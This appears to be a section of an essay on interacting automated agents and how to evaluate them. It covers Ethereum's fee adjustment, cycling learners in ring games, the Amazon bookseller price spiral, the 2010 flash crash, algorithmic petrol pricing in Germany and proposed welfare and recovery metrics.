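A simple example shows where the 6% comes from. Suppose every user is willing to pay up to 100, and there are always enough users to fill a block. Blocks are then full when the fee is below 100 and empty when it is above. A fee of 105 produces an empty block and falls to 91.9, which fills the next block and raises the fee to 103.4. Each pair of blocks multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or about 0.984, so the fee drifts down. Eventually a full block leaves the fee still below 100, so the next block is full too. This happens about once every 16 blocks, so about 53% of blocks are full and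 the average block is 6% above target.

Leonardos and colleagues found that real blocks came closer to the target, averaging about 2.9% above it at first and about 2.0% above it after Ethereum changed how it creates blocks. They also proved that a slightly different rule, which multiplies the fee by $(1+d)^{(g_n-T)/T}$, would make blocks average exactly the target even if the fee never settled. Under that rule, an empty block exactly reverses the fee increase from a full block.

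The instability does little harm here because a full block followed by an empty one carries as many transactions as two half-full blocks. Instability can do more harm on roads. When all the traffic switches back and forth between two identical roads, each road carries half of it on average, but the average delay can approach $2^p$ times the lowest possible.

The Ethereum result covers only block size. In simulations by Leonardos and colleagues, the fee stayed within 12.5% of the price that would have met the target block size, but a user in a hurry may still have to pay the higher end of that range. The computers that run the network also have to process full blocks, and an average block size near the target doesn't help a machine that can't keep up with them.

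### Learners that beat the equilibrium

Cycling can also be better for the agents themselves than converging. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) showed this with a version of Jordan's ring in which every $a_i$, the payoff for playing the first action while the next agent plays the second, has the same value $M$.

At the only Nash equilibrium, each agent gets $M/(M+1)$, so the three together get less than 3 however large $M$ is. Under the replicator dynamic, play from almost every starting point moves away from this equilibrium and approaches the loop of six outcomes in which exactly two agents choose the same action. At each of these outcomes, one agent gets $M$, one gets 1 and one gets 0, for a total of $M+1$, the highest possible in this game. With $M = 9$, the agents get 10 in total on the loop and 2.7 at equilibrium.

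The total doesn't show how the payoff is divided. At each outcome on the loop, the agent that gets 0 has to unlearn its old preference before it switches, and this wait is longer the more that preference has built up. A short calculation for $M = 1$ shows that each wait eventually lasts about as long as the previous two combined, so each is about 1.6 times as long as the one before. An agent's average payoff since the start falls to about 0.5 by the end of its own wait, then rises to about 0.81 before its next wait begins.

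The low point of 0.5 equals the agent's equilibrium payoff. An agent can guarantee itself that payoff by mixing its actions in the right proportions, and a learner with low regret does at least as well in the long run. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) applies similar reasoning to a wider class of games, in which players with two actions each are arranged in a ring. Under some conditions on the payoffs, the learners' average total payoff is at least as high as in the worst Nash equilibrium.

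Low regret alone doesn't guarantee a better outcome, because agents that stay at the worst equilibrium forever also have no regret. Ligett and Piliouras (2011) therefore attribute the improvement to particular learning rules that arise naturally. They also describe the game as a proof of concept. It shows that cycling can help agents, but not how often it does.

### Two booksellers

In April 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a book about flies above \$23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen had learned of the listing when a member of his lab tried to buy the out-of-print *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at \$35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost \$1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s \$23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen followed the two prices and worked out the rules behind them.

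Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. In one round, both prices therefore grew by a factor of

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684,$$

or about 27%. When the lab found the listing, bordeebook was asking about \$2.2 million. Ten rounds multiply that by about 10.8, which gives the peak of \$23,698,655.93 on 18 April. If bordeebook's price had started at \$100, the same rules would have taken it past \$23 million in 52 days.

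Neither program learned anything, so explaining this doesn't require a theorem about learning. As Eisen noted, prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have had this effect. Both rules also made some business sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper, and Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

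Either program would have changed its price once and then stopped if its rival's price had been fixed. Each seller could have tested its program this way and found nothing wrong. The problem appeared only when the two programs reacted to each other's prices, but anyone who knew both rules could have predicted it by multiplying two numbers.

The harm was small, since buyers could choose a used copy and the sellers lost at most some sales. On 19 April profnath cut its price to \$106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to \$134.97. Ethereum's fee also moves by fixed percentages, but it falls when users stop buying. The booksellers' programs responded only to each other's prices, so the lack of buyers did not stop the rise.

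### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated trading did much more damage on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing \$1 trillion in market value. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares.

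Investors were already nervous that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. In the E-Mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, the value of waiting buy orders had fallen by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

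High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, the program would respond to 27,000 contracts of extra trading by selling about 2,400 more, even though there were almost no new buyers.

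The E-Mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then steadied and began to recover. Trading in some individual shares was still getting worse, because many firms' systems had shut down in response to the sudden price changes. With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders went through at a penny a share and others at \$100,000.

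The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that automated execution of a large order can set off extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores prices. The same company had once made a similar sale using several methods that took account of price, time and volume. On that occasion, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

But the program was not the only cause. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling as buyers were running out. US authorities later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with deceptive orders, but some researchers doubt that these orders could have caused it.

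The official account doesn't depend on any of these algorithms learning. As with the booksellers, the trouble came from rules that different firms wrote separately and that reinforced each other. Kirilenko and colleagues describe the crash as unrelated algorithms setting off a cascade through the whole market, which is close to what people fear from independently trained agents.

The day looked bad but fairly ordinary from closing prices alone, with the main indices down about 3%. The losses fell on investors whose orders happened to go through during those minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, so an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

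### Steady profits at drivers' expense

The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for a less visible harm at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, they reported that stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% after adopting the software. Stations without competitors didn't raise theirs, which suggests that the software increased margins by weakening competition.

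The study's clearest evidence comes from places with just two stations. Margins didn't change if only one station adopted the software, but they rose by 28% if both did. The increase appeared only after about a year. One explanation is that the programs slowly learned that undercutting each other wasn't profitable.

The researchers had no list of stations that used the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals, so they may have misclassified some stations. Stations may also have adopted the software when their margins were about to change anyway, so the researchers used the adoption decisions of the stations' brands to account for this. The link between software and margins is therefore less certain than in a simulation, but it comes from real businesses.

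German petrol prices change several times a day, so a simple test for convergence might flag these stations for the wrong reason. Drivers can see these changes but not a higher average margin. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin adds about €1.10 each time a driver fills a 50-litre tank, which few would notice.

### What to monitor instead

Piliouras and colleagues call for "dynamically grounded metrics" to replace measures based on equilibrium. Their 2026 paper studies learning rules in games, not deployed agents, but their reason applies to both. In congestion games, the equilibria that determine the price of anarchy can be unstable, so learners would almost never converge to them. A guarantee about the worst equilibrium may therefore describe an outcome that won't occur.

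One alternative is to measure average welfare along the path play takes. The Price of Sinking, which Hakim and colleagues describe, compares the best possible total payoff with the average total in the worst sink equilibrium, so it gives a sensible score to play that never settles. In the ring game with $M = 9$, every outcome on the loop has the highest possible total, so the score is perfect.

That score counts only the players' gains. If the players are sellers, a high total may mean that buyers are paying too much, so a platform should also count buyers' gains. The platform also needs a benchmark, since an average margin doesn't by itself show whether prices are too high. For petrol, wholesale prices and stations without competitors provide one. In a new market for AI agents, the operator could briefly replace one seller's agent with a program that always chooses its best reply and see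 whether prices fall.

Evaluations should report the range of outcomes and the worst loss to any one participant alongside the average. The range would have distinguished Ethereum's fee, which stayed within a narrow band when demand was steady, from the book price, which had no upper limit. A price ceiling in either bookseller's program would have stopped the spiral. The worst loss matters most in cases like the flash crash, when a few minutes of trading can ruin some participants without much effect on the day's average.

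Operators should also measure how quickly a system recovers. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short trading pauses followed by auctions to reopen the market, so that rules known in advance coordinate the return of buyers and sellers.

Fast recovery can conflict with convergence. In one of the simulations by Leonardos and colleagues, Ethereum's fee settled when $d$ was below about 0.08. If demand jumps and the right fee doubles, however, a fee with $d = 0.05$ needs 15 full blocks to catch up, or three minutes at 12 seconds per block. With $d = 0.125$, it needs only six, or about 72 seconds. Users might reasonably prefer the fee that adjusts faster, even if it never settles.
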